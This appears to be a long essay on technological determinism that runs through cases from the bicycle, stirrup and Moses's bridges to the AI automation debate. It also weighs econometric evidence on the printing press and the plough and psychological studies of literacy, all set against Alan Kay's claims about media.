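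Pinch and Bijker's example was the penny-farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s. "Young men of means and nerve" rode it for sport. Women were expected to ride tricycles, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people who hated bicycles threw stones at riders. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle because it had a rear chain drive and a fairly low front wheel, but it failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker therefore describe the invention of the modern "safety" bicycle as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898.

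The air tyre had an equally roundabout history. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then cyclists began to win races on it. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won every National Cyclists' Union championship for safety bicycles on air tyres, and by 1893 the union had stopped holding championships for high-wheelers. Pinch and Bijker conclude that sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, and that nothing obliged them to judge it by speed.

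This convincingly explains how people came to want the tyre. But although they chose to care about speed, they had no say in whether air tyres were faster. Paul Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also objected that the approach includes too little about the wider society and about the social groups on which its explanations depend. The story also ends when the design settles, so it leaves out most of bicycles' later effects on their riders.

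In *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974), the Welsh literary and cultural critic Raymond Williams objected to McLuhan's view because, if the medium is the cause, everything else people call history becomes an effect, including who owned and paid for the stations. He traced television back to work on electricity, telegraphy, photography and radio, much of which served military and commercial purposes. Broadcasting to the home came later, when manufacturers could sell receivers to families who had moved away from their relatives and lived more privately. Britain gave its broadcasts to a public corporation funded by a licence fee, while American networks sold advertising. Williams compared a week of programmes on British and Californian channels in 1973 and found large differences in how they used their airtime.

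Williams showed that television takes different forms in different countries and does not affect them all in the same way. This does not fully refute McLuhan, who believed that the form of a medium affects people whatever the programmes are, a claim that cannot be tested with programme schedules. Williams also wrote that technology sets limits and exerts pressures, which is close to a weak determinism.

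### The stirrup

The historian Lynn White made a famous claim for the power of a small invention. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), he argued that the stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century and let a rider charge with a lance under his arm, putting the horse's weight behind the blow. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the advantage, seized church lands and granted them to men who would serve him on horseback, and feudal society grew out of these grants.

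Each step needs its own evidence. In their review the following year, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough", Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton found very little of it. Sawyer, who covered the stirrup, objected that its arrival date was uncertain and that owning stirrups does not prove that anyone fought in the new way. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries after Martel, still shows many Norman horsemen holding their lances overarm.

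White was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and he noted that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but went on fighting on foot. If so, the stirrup cannot explain why the Franks became feudal. A historian would need to know why the Franks took to fighting on horseback when the Anglo-Saxons did not, presumably because of differences in land, kings and the cost of horses.

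### Robert Moses's low bridges

The American political theorist Langdon Winner agreed that naive determinism was wrong, but he thought the sociologists had overcorrected. In his view, explaining every machine by the interests behind it implied that the machine itself didn't matter. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, first published in 1980, Winner (1986) argued that the design of a thing can settle a political question. His opening example was some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, would find it hard to reach Moses's new park at Jones Beach.

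Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Caro heard it from Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a planner, also told Caro that he had once measured a parkway bridge with a yardstick and found it was eleven feet high.

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges checked the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found no evidence of Moses's intention apart from these two interviews, which took place decades after the event. Almost all American parkways banned buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads. Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", but concluded that the bridges had not kept anyone from the beach. He also collected errors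 from later versions of the story, including claims that Moses was an architect and that the parkways were the only route to the sea.

Pointing out that buses could take other roads works better against those later versions than against Caro, who wrote that buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous" (quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*). The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal and printed a bus timetable, which they had thought of publishing alone as the shortest refutation ever. The timetable shows that buses ran, but not that they used the parkway. Woolgar and Cooper thought the story could never be settled and compared it to an urban legend. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) answered that correcting Winner's facts had not been his main purpose. He said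 he had picked revisionist sources "with care" to argue against theories of social control, so his version needs checking too.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, later compared the heights of the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. This makes Shapiro's account more believable, though low bridges are also cheaper to build. Moses also kept people out by vetoing a railway branch to Jones Beach. Mobilities Journal's *Robert Moses' Southern State Parkway* adds that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that these permits were very hard to get for buses carrying Black passengers. However, Ballon and Jackson (2015), in *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, write that Moses cultivated an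 image of unlimited power but had to trim his projects more often than people realise.

Moses probably did want the bridges low partly to keep buses out, but the bus ban, the permits and the missing railway would have kept out most of the same people without them. Unlike a permit requirement, which an official can abolish quickly, the low bridges still block twelve-foot buses, and drivers who forget this still hit them.

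Winner had better examples for his general point, such as the steps and narrow doors that kept many disabled people out of public buildings, usually because nobody had considered their needs. A flight of steps is a serious barrier to someone in a wheelchair, which counts against Joerges's argument that buildings constrain people through the rights attached to them, and only rarely and trivially through their form.

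Another example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed with no intention of hurting small farmers. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use one profitably. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The harvester was not the only cause, because in 1964 the United States ended the programme that had supplied growers with cheap Mexican labour. But the machine's price and size favoured big farms.

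In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* (Winner, 2020), Winner kept the example of the bridges and used it to invite readers to look for similar designs elsewhere, including in algorithms. He also placed the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which is a different road.

### Hughes on momentum and Dafoe on competition

Winner observed that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make it hard to change. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, developed a similar idea, which he called "technological momentum". He thought constructivists describe young systems well, while determinists are closer to the truth about old ones.

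One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and the war greatly enlarged the business. Afterwards it needed work for its plants and its engineers, who had a rare skill, so it went on to make methanol and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s cheap oil had made synthetic petrol unprofitable. In December 1933 IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a market for it. Past commitments had made the agreement much more attractive, though the chemistry did not require it and the directors could have written off the investment. Hughes thought that people could redirect even a mature system, but only with great effort or after an outside shock.

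The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a different reconciliation in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He first separated claims that critics tend to lump together, such as that technology shapes society and that it develops beyond anyone's control. He argued that the answer depends on scale. A historian who studies one design over ten years will find disputes and accidents that could have gone another way, but over centuries and whole continents, the same kinds of technology keep prevailing.

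Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. A society can refuse a useful weapon or machine, but its rivals may then conquer it, outgrow it, or frighten it into adopting the technology. The pressure to adopt comes from these rivals rather than from the machine itself. This fills a gap in Heilbroner, who never quite explained why a society could not decline the steam-mill.

A popular counterexample is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which is supposed to have given up guns and gone back to swords. Joerges cites a review by the historian Conrad Totman that found no such policy or result. Even the popular version fits Dafoe's argument quite well, because Japan had few foreign rivals to worry about until American warships arrived in 1853.

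The mechanism applies only to tools that help a society win, and only where competition is fierce. It may explain why every industrial power built railways, but not why Britain funded broadcasting through a licence fee. The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that a tool was useful is that the societies using it survived.

### The same argument about AI

In October 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, revived the determinist case in the essay "The future of AI is already written". They relied on simultaneous invention, as Heilbroner had, and on competition between nations, as Dafoe had. They concluded that full automation is coming whatever anyone decides, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

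This goes well beyond the evidence. Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but it is not evidence of who will own the invention or what laws will govern it. Competition is a better argument, though a weaker one if the rivals can reach an agreement. The authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the opposite side in "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They explicitly rejected determinism and argued that AI would change society slowly, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it, as factories did for electric motors. In their view, this gives institutions time to stay in control. But although electricity spread slowly, it still reached nearly every factory. Slow change gives people more time to choose how to use a technology,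 but it doesn't make the technology easier to refuse.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds determinist language in Joe Biden's January 2025 farewell address, which it reads as presenting AI as a new thing acting on people. That reading is only partly right, because Biden also called for safeguards, which would make no sense if he thought the outcome was fixed.

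### Which objections reach Kay

Pinch and Bijker explain how a device gets its form, so their account does little to weaken Kay's claim that media change minds. But it does weaken his picture of a designer who takes responsibility for a medium, because other people will partly redesign that medium. Racing cyclists contributed as much to the air tyre as Dunlop did, and the Dynabook, which Kay designed for children, influenced machines that companies then developed for offices.

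Williams's objection is more serious because Kay called television pernicious as though it were one thing. If ownership and funding change what television does, governments and advertisers deserve some of the blame. Kay can still answer that watching television takes time away from reading, whoever pays for it.

Sawyer and Hilton's criticism applies to Kay's argument from print, which also moved from an invention to a new kind of society through several steps, with little evidence for each. Historians of print have had a similar dispute, in which Elizabeth Eisenstein stressed the powers of the printing press, while Adrian Johns stressed the people who made printed books trustworthy.

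Hughes's idea of momentum is the most useful to Kay because it explains how designers can matter a great deal at first and very little later. By the time Kay was asking for a pen on the iPad, Apple already had a successful phone, an app store and millions of customers used to both.

Dafoe's mechanism is harder for Kay to accept. If competition selects media over the long run, it will favour those that make a country richer or stronger, which may not be the ones that make people think better. Kay could hope that the same media do both, as print and science may have done. If they don't, a careful designer can still improve a product for a decade or two, but competition will determine which kinds of product survive.

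These writers studied designs, institutions and armies. None measured whether people reasoned differently after learning to use a tool, so Kay's claim about thinking needs a different kind of evidence.

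## Statistics from the past: the printing press and the plough

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein gave a more scholarly version of Kay's premise that print changed how its readers thought. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), she argued that other historians took the press for granted and badly underrated it. Before print, each scribe who copied a table of planetary positions added new mistakes. A press produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, so astronomers in different countries could work from the same figures and report errors to the publisher, who could correct them in a second edition. Eisenstein called this stability "typographical fixity", and she thought that plentiful, stable texts contributed greatly to both the Reformation and modern science.

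Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the machine did not supply this stability. Early printers pirated one another's books, corrected pages halfway through a print run and sometimes put false names on title pages. No two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio are identical. People trusted a book if they had reason to trust whoever printed or sold it, and that trust depended on guilds, licences and the reputations of particular shops. One of Eisenstein's examples was the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could compare rival tables because he owned them in print. But Brahe also set up his own press and paper mill on his island, which suggests that he did not want to leave his work to ordinary printers.

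Eisenstein and Johns debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. The best evidence on Eisenstein's side is the errata list, which is useful only if many copies contain the same mistake. In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the error reached Bible readers all over the country, whereas a scribe's slip would have spoiled only one Bible. So the press did make copies alike, but Johns was right that this did not make them correct or persuade anyone to believe them. If accuracy and trust depended on guilds and reputable shops, a country that imported presses without them might not have got the same results.

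Eisenstein and Johns both argued from particular cases. Economists have since tried to measure the effects of the press by comparing hundreds of cities.

### Did cities with a press grow faster?

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, about one in nine of those in the records Dittmar (2011) assembled for *Information Technology and Economic Change*. Nobody has income figures for most sixteenth-century cities, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. Because deaths outnumbered births in the towns of the time, a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who mostly went where they could earn a living.

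His main comparison covers 495 cities between 1500 and 1600, of which 135 had early presses. He adjusted for each city's size, country, access to the sea or a river, university, status as a capital and security of property. Over the century, the cities with early presses gained about 21 per cent in size relative to similar cities without them. In the previous century, when most of them got a press only late on, they had not grown reliably faster than the rest. If printers had simply chosen cities that were already growing faster, the advantage should have appeared before the presses arrived.

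A press helped its own city so much because books were hard to carry elsewhere. They were heavy, and damp ruined them. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo, in Spain, cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Dittmar thinks the most valuable products were manuals for merchants. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed book of mathematics, was for youths "who look forward to mercantile pursuits". Readers of such books practised calculating interest, converting currency and dividing profits. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494.

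If these books drove the growth, trading cities should have gained most. Dittmar looked separately at 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300. Ports with a press had a very large growth advantage, while the advantage of other cities with a press was small enough to be due to chance. This fits his explanation well, but only 16 of the ports had an early press, so chance growth in a few of them could account for much of the result.

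Economists who studied whole economies had found no evidence that printing raised productivity. That does not contradict the city figures, because printing was a tiny industry and most people lived in the country. But migrants who came to a city with a press might otherwise have gone to a city without one. Dittmar's estimate that printing accounted for 18 per cent of city growth in the century assumes that few would have.

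### Distance from Mainz

Printers preferred cities with large populations, universities and rich backers, and a researcher can adjust only for the attractions that left a record. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning a factor that affects who gets a tool but affects the outcome only through that tool. Casting metal type required an alloy whose recipe Gutenberg's circle kept secret. Nearly all the early printers had learned the trade from him, his partners or their former apprentices, and those who set out from Mainz were more likely to settle in nearby cities than in distant ones.

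An invented example shows the method, with religion as the outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of the cities near Mainz have a press, compared with 10 per cent of those far away. Suppose 62 per cent of the near cities have a Protestant majority, compared with 53 per cent of the far ones. For every 100 cities, the near group has 30 more presses and 9 more Protestant cities. If distance matters only because it affects who gets a press, those 30 presses must have produced the 9 extra Protestant cities. A press therefore raises a city's chance of becoming Protestant by 9/30, or 30 percentage points.

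The calculation compares near cities with far ones, whether or not they have presses, so it doesn't matter why a particular printer chose a particular town. It does depend on the assumption that distance affected religion only through the presses. Suppose that the near cities also had more travelling preachers, who account for 3 of the 9 extra Protestant cities. The presses then account for only 6, and the estimate falls from 30 points to 20. Even a small effect of distance by another route can change the estimate a lot, because the method divides by the gap in presses, and the smaller that gap is, the larger the error.

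In Dittmar's data on 410 cities, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of an early press by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the century by about 2 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives his estimate that a press added 78 per cent to a city's size. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a city three times as large as it would otherwise have been. Because the difference in growth was small, any other reason for distant cities to grow slightly more slowly could also account for much of the estimated effect.

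In two sensible checks, Dittmar found that distance from Mainz did not predict growth before Gutenberg, and that distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no significant effect. To explain why this estimate was so much larger than his first, he suggests, among other things, that cities near Mainz had a richer print culture, which a simple record of whether they had a press does not capture. That is plausible, but it means that the 78 per cent is not really the effect of one press, so the simpler figure of 21 per cent is the better guide.

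### The press and the Reformation

Martin Luther published his attack on the sale of indulgences in 1517, and within three years his writings had sold over 300,000 copies. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin used distance from Mainz to estimate how much the press contributed to the success of Luther's movement. He concluded that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

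A simple count shows almost no difference between cities with and without a press. In Rubin's first draft, from January 2011, which covered cities of the Holy Roman Empire with at least 5,000 inhabitants, 55.2 per cent of those with a press became Protestant, compared with 54.7 per cent of those without. Rubin argued that this hides a real effect, because the Catholic Church was one of the printers' best customers. Presses clustered in university towns and bishops' seats, and the bishops' towns were slow to leave the Church. In the 2012 draft, Rubin adjusted for these features, distance from Luther's Wittenberg and many other factors, and estimated that cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. The estimated effect becomes very large only when distance from Mainz is used as an instrument.

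How large it becomes has varied a good deal between drafts. Rubin's second draft, from June 2011, counted any city within ten miles of a press, and the third extended the sample beyond the Empire to central and western Europe.

| Draft | Cities | Press by 1500 | Protestant by | Added chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | in the city | 1560 | 19.5 |
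| Rubin, June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | within ten miles | 1600 | 57.4 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | Central and western Europe | in the city | 1530 | 52.1 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | Central and western Europe | in the city | 1560 | 43.6 |
| Rubin, May 2012 | Central and western Europe | in the city | 1600 | 28.7 |

The drafts do not strictly contradict each other, since the cities, the measure, the date and the statistical method all changed, and authors are supposed to improve their drafts. But the estimate is imprecise, because a series of reasonable choices moved it between 20 and 57 points. In a footnote to the 2012 draft, Rubin adds that a different standard method gives a slightly negative effect for 1600, though not a statistically significant one. The decline from 1530 to 1600 makes historical sense, because presses spread to more cities and princes increasingly decided the matter. The most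 believable claim is that the press helped the Reformation get started.

The two economists' results also conflict on whether cities far from Mainz grew more slowly after 1500. Dittmar's calculation depends on that pattern. Rubin looked for it in his own sample, which left out countries where every city ended up with the same religion, and did not find it.

The way the press helped Luther does not fit well with Kay's view that a medium changes people because they learn to read and write it. Probably no more than 30 per cent of people could read even in sophisticated towns, and 5 or 10 per cent was more usual elsewhere. Luther's supporters relied on insulting pictures of the pope and on pamphlets of about eight pages, which somebody read aloud in an inn or a marketplace. Most of the people they reached had not learned the medium. In many cities the council then brought in Protestant preachers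 and took over the Church's property. This is good evidence that the press changed society. Values may have changed too, but a council's decision does not show how many townspeople had changed their minds.

Rubin also answered Johns, who had shown that people went on copying by hand for well over a century after Gutenberg. Rubin accepted this but replied that the Reformation needed the speed of print. That is fair, since a pamphlet full of misprints could still serve Luther's purpose. It also means that Rubin's results, like Dittmar's, do not test Eisenstein's idea of fixity.

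### Towns with clocks

Some towns may have been good at acquiring any new machine. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini's *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (2021) found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clockmakers were often locksmiths or goldsmiths, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith, so a town that could keep a clock running had people who could also repair a press. They used past solar eclipses as an instrumental variable for clocks, on the theory that eclipses encouraged people to build astronomical instruments, from which clocks developed.

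The clock estimate changed between drafts as well. In their 2019 draft, Boerner and colleagues put the effect of clocks on presses at about 16 points, using data on 743 cities, 30 per cent of which had a clock by 1450. The direction of the effect is plausible, though its size is uncertain. Such an effect is a problem for research on the press, because the skilled metalworkers who attracted a printer might have made the town prosper anyway. Dittmar had found that German presses were no more common near metalworking districts, but goldsmiths and locksmiths worked in towns, often far from any iron mill.

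Clocks might also have changed what people valued. Thoreau suspected that the railway had made his neighbours more punctual, and Boerner and colleagues suggested that town clocks had done something similar before the Reformation. John Calvin lived in Geneva, which had had a public clock since 1406. He preached against wasting time and wrote of "minutes", which was very unusual in the sixteenth century. Yet Boerner and colleagues found no reliable direct link between clocks and Calvinism, although they warned that adjusting for country removed most of the variation needed to detect one. A separate paper, *Time for Growth* (Boerner and Severgnini, 2019), reported that cities that got clocks early grew faster between 1500 and 1700, and that clocks were associated with a more long-term outlook today. The abstract of the 2025 journal version keeps the finding about population but no longer mentions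 outlook.

### What is wrong with "distance from"

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, criticised the instrument that all these studies of the press use, distance from Mainz. By 1480 printers were working in more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries. A city that wanted a press by 1500 could usually have found a printer much closer than Mainz, so distance from Mainz should hardly have mattered by then.

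Zhao argues that the statistics show an effect anyway because neighbouring cities resemble each other in many ways, so distance from almost anywhere will seem to matter. The fullest test concerned Wittenberg, because other economists had used distance from it as an instrument for Protestantism. Zhao took an earlier analysis of German cities and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places in turn, including Karl Marx's birthplace and an arbitrary point in the Black Forest. Distance from 24 of the 25 predicted which cities became Protestant. By this method, being close to Rome appeared to make a city more likely to become Protestant, and the effect was over three times as strong as that of being close to Wittenberg.

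Zhao also simulated a country in which distance from one point determined everything, then tested distance from another, irrelevant point. The irrelevant point appeared significant about 94 per cent of the time. Real studies would go wrong less often, because the simulated country had no random variation and Zhao sampled 1,000 places in it. But the simulation shows that a significant result is poor evidence that a researcher has found the right centre.

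Dittmar's check with five other cities is a partial defence, because none of them gave a significant effect on growth. His comparison of growth before and after Gutenberg does not depend on distance, and it is the strongest part of the research on the press. The larger estimates from both economists depend on an instrument that I would not trust to separate the effect of the press from everything else that varied across Europe.

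### The plough and beliefs about women

The plough, a much older tool, provides the closest historical test of the claim about values. In *Woman's Role in Economic Development* (1970), the Danish economist Ester Boserup contrasted plough farming with farming by hoe or digging stick. Women did much of the work when farming was done with hand tools. Controlling a plough and the animals that pull it takes strength, and ploughing is hard to combine with looking after small children. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children often did. Boserup argued that men in plough societies came to work in the fields and women in the home, and that people then came to regard this arrangement as natural.

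Boserup's hypothesis differs from Kay's argument about media in that most of the women whose lives the plough changed never used one. The plough changed who did which work, and that division of work then altered what everyone approved of, including people who later moved to a city and forgot about farming.

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in "On the Origins of Gender Roles", published in 2013. They began with an atlas in which anthropologists had recorded the customs of more than 1,200 ethnic groups, including whether each group traditionally used the plough. They matched the groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population had ancestors who ploughed. Then they compared this share with women's work and with attitudes.

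In 2000 the share of women who had or wanted a job outside the home ranged from under 20 per cent in Pakistan to about 90 per cent in Burundi. After adjusting for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that the share was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in countries where no one's did. Women also owned fewer firms where ancestors had used the plough. These outcomes could reflect laws, wages or a lack of childcare as much as anyone's values. Surveys give more direct evidence of values, and in them people with plough-using ancestors were more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

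Societies that already wanted women at home may have been keener to adopt the plough. The paper addresses this by using local climate and soil as an instrument. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them in a short season. Places suited to wheat, barley and rye had more ploughs and have less equal gender roles today. Like distance from Mainz, this instrument has a weakness, because the land suited to wheat is mostly in particular parts of the world, which have much else in common.

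The evidence from immigrants' children is stronger. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn studied people who grew up in the United States or Europe with parents from elsewhere. These children shared the laws, schools and job market of the country where they lived, and almost none of them would have ploughed a field. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less equal views about women and men, and the daughters were less likely to go out to work. Their attitudes cannot simply be a response to the economy of their parents' homeland, so families or communities must have passed something on.

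But immigrant parents may pass on to a daughter their religion, their view of marriage and the opinions of relatives, and the comparison cannot show which of these goes back to the plough. In 2015 Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Sandholt Jensen and Christian Volmar Skovsgaard proposed a rival explanation, that gender roles are less equal where people have farmed for longest. They too found support for it among the children of immigrants. The regions with the oldest farming and the regions that used the plough overlap heavily, so the same families can be evidence for both theories.

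### Neighbouring countries as evidence

A more general objection to persistence research, as economists call work that traces modern differences to the distant past, is that neighbouring countries are not independent evidence. France, Belgium and Germany all have a history of ploughing, but they also resemble each other in law, religion and income because they have traded, fought and borrowed from one another for centuries. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence about the plough is like polling three people in one household and reporting three independent opinions. Before European expansion, the plough was common across Europe, North Africa and much of Asia, and rare in the Americas and most of Africa south of the Sahara. A table with more than 150 countries may therefore contain only a handful of independent cases.

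In 2019, the economic historian Morgan Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with made-up numbers, which were random except that nearby places received similar values. In many of the studies, the made-up numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history had. This shows that the usual tests make such findings look far more certain than they are, though it does not prove any particular finding false.

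Timothy Conley and Kelly published a stricter procedure in 2025. Researchers using it first remove broad trends across the map, then treat large groups of neighbouring places as single clusters, and finally check whether artificial data would have done equally well. Anna Baiardi and Andrea Naghi re-examined the plough study in 2024 using machine learning, which allows the effects of climate, income and other controls to be more complicated than a straight line. This guards against a badly chosen formula, but no method of adjustment can increase the number of continents being compared.

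In the plough study, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn compared countries, districts within the same country, and ethnic groups within the same district, and found the same pattern each time. The comparisons within countries remove differences in national law and much of the difference in geography, so I find them more persuasive than the comparison across countries. They still cannot rule out the influence of other customs that each group inherited along with its farming methods.

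The historian Gareth Austin, who studies African economies, has criticised economists for a different fault, a "compression of history" in which they connect a remote cause to a modern result and skip the centuries between. Those centuries matter for the plough, because Sweden and Denmark were plough societies and are now among the most equal countries in the world for women. Boserup's hypothesis can still hold as a tendency, but a society can evidently abandon the values its tools encouraged, and fairly quickly. A theory of persistence also needs to explain how those values lasted in Pakistan and faded in Sweden, which the plough can't explain because both countries had it.

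### From cities and countries to minds

Even with a perfect instrument, these results would not establish Kay's claim about thinking, because a pattern across groups may not hold for individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in 1950 with data from the 1930 American census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had settled in states where the rest of the population was more literate.

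The same mistake is easy to make with the press. A port that grew after 1500 may have had a few dozen merchants who learned bookkeeping from a printed manual, and perhaps came to reason about risk and profit in a new way. Their success would have drawn in thousands of porters, sailors and servants who never opened a book. The population figures would be the same if the merchants had learned only to fill in a ledger.

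## Readers and non-readers compared

Giving the same puzzle to people who read and people who don't is a more direct test of Kay's claim about reading. Several psychologists have run this test, partly because historians and anthropologists had already made bold claims about writing, a much older medium than print.

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary critic Ian Watt made the best-known of these claims in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963). As the psychologist David Olson summarises it, they argued that alphabetic writing separated myth sharply from history and encouraged specialised kinds of thought based on awareness of language and on formal logic. They singled out the alphabet because it is easy to learn. According to *Literacy in Traditional Societies* (Goody, 1968), a reader of Chinese needs at least 3,000 characters and normally takes about twenty years to become fully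 proficient. Goody later explained more exactly, in a passage reprinted as *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, that writing gives speech a lasting form, so people can go back over it and criticise it. A reader can put two statements side by side and see a contradiction that a listener may miss when hearing them a day apart.

The classicist Eric Havelock thought in *The Alphabetic Mind* (1986) that the alphabet had transformed what Greeks could say and think within three or four centuries of its invention around 700 BC. Walter Ong stressed in *Writing Restructures Thought* that a spoken word disappears as someone says it, whereas writing makes the whole word seem present at once.

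If learning to write does this to each person, readers, wherever they learned, should be better than non-readers from the same village at drawing conclusions, defining words and sorting things into abstract classes. But the historical claim could be true without the psychological one. In *Unpackaging literacy* (1978), the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole pointed out that a way of arguing may begin in written texts and later pass from teacher to pupil in conversation, or even through talk on television. So even if Greek philosophers needed writing to invent formal logic, a child today may be able to learn some without it.

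### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tried to observe such a change as it happened. In 1931 and 1932 he led expeditions to villages in Uzbekistan and mountain camps in Kirghizia. He and his colleague Lev Vygotsky believed that people use signs to control their own behaviour much as they use tools to control their surroundings, so a culture with different signs should produce different thinking.

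In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, into which his team slipped problems resembling local riddles. The team compared five groups. Two of them, women in remote villages and peasants who farmed for themselves, were illiterate. The other three were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, activists on collective farms, and women at a teacher-training school.

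One riddle was a syllogism, an argument in which two statements together imply a third. The interviewer said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager answered that there were different sorts of bears and that he had seen only a black one. When the interviewer pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." He added that he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer, that the bears there are white.

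The illiterate villagers also tended to group objects by how people use them. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant, would not separate a log from a hammer, a saw and a hatchet, because the tools would be useless without wood. People with only a year or two of school usually sorted by category and drew the expected conclusions at once. Luria concluded that new kinds of work, and schooling above all, had changed how people thought.

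The villager who refused to discuss white bears was reasoning soundly. He held that only a witness can say what a place is like, and since he wasn't a witness, he couldn't say. He rejected the rule that he must accept the questioner's statements and use nothing else. The state was also pushing peasants into collective farms at the time, and a cautious man might well have refused to vouch for a stranger's facts. Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to Luria's book on the expeditions, suspected that the schooled villagers were applying ways of thinking they already had to a new kind of problem, whereas Luria thought they were acquiring new ones.

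Even if Luria was right about the change, he could not tell what had caused it. Literacy classes, schools and collective farms had all arrived together. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* quotes the expedition's stated purpose, which was to study the effects of a more complex economy and a rising "general cultural level". The activists who ran the collective farms planned production, allocated work and argued in meetings, and they were probably more confident and ambitious than their neighbours to begin with. Many of them could barely read, yet they too had moved towards abstract categories, which makes it harder to attribute the change to literacy.

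### Schoolchildren in Senegal

In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield, who worked with Jerome Bruner, compared Wolof children in Senegal who went to school with those who did not. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes one of her tasks. The children sorted pictures or objects, which they could group by colour, shape or function, and then explained their choices. The schoolchildren switched principles between rounds more often. They also gave reasons in whole sentences, such as "these are red", and could easily say why things were alike, which the other children found difficult.

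Greenfield took this as evidence of a general capacity for abstract thought, and proposed that writing produces it because a writer must make the meaning clear to someone who can't see what the writer sees. She and Bruner wrote that technologies such as written language "push cognitive growth better, earlier and longer than others". This may be the African research Kay had in mind when he conceded that acquiring a script is not enough to change an oral society. But it can neither support nor refute his concession, because Greenfield had no group of children who could read but had never been to school. Her schoolchildren had also spent years answering questions from adults who already knew the answers, which prepared them well for a psychologist's questions.

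Cole, Donald Sharp and Charles Lave examined the effect of school more closely in Yucatán, Mexico, where some people had many years of schooling and others very few. According to LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's laboratory, unschooled people did as well as schooled ones when a problem depended on how familiar things work together. They did worse when they had to sort things into categories, unless the task made the categories obvious. Like Luria's villagers, they were also more likely to treat a hypothetical question as a question of fact.

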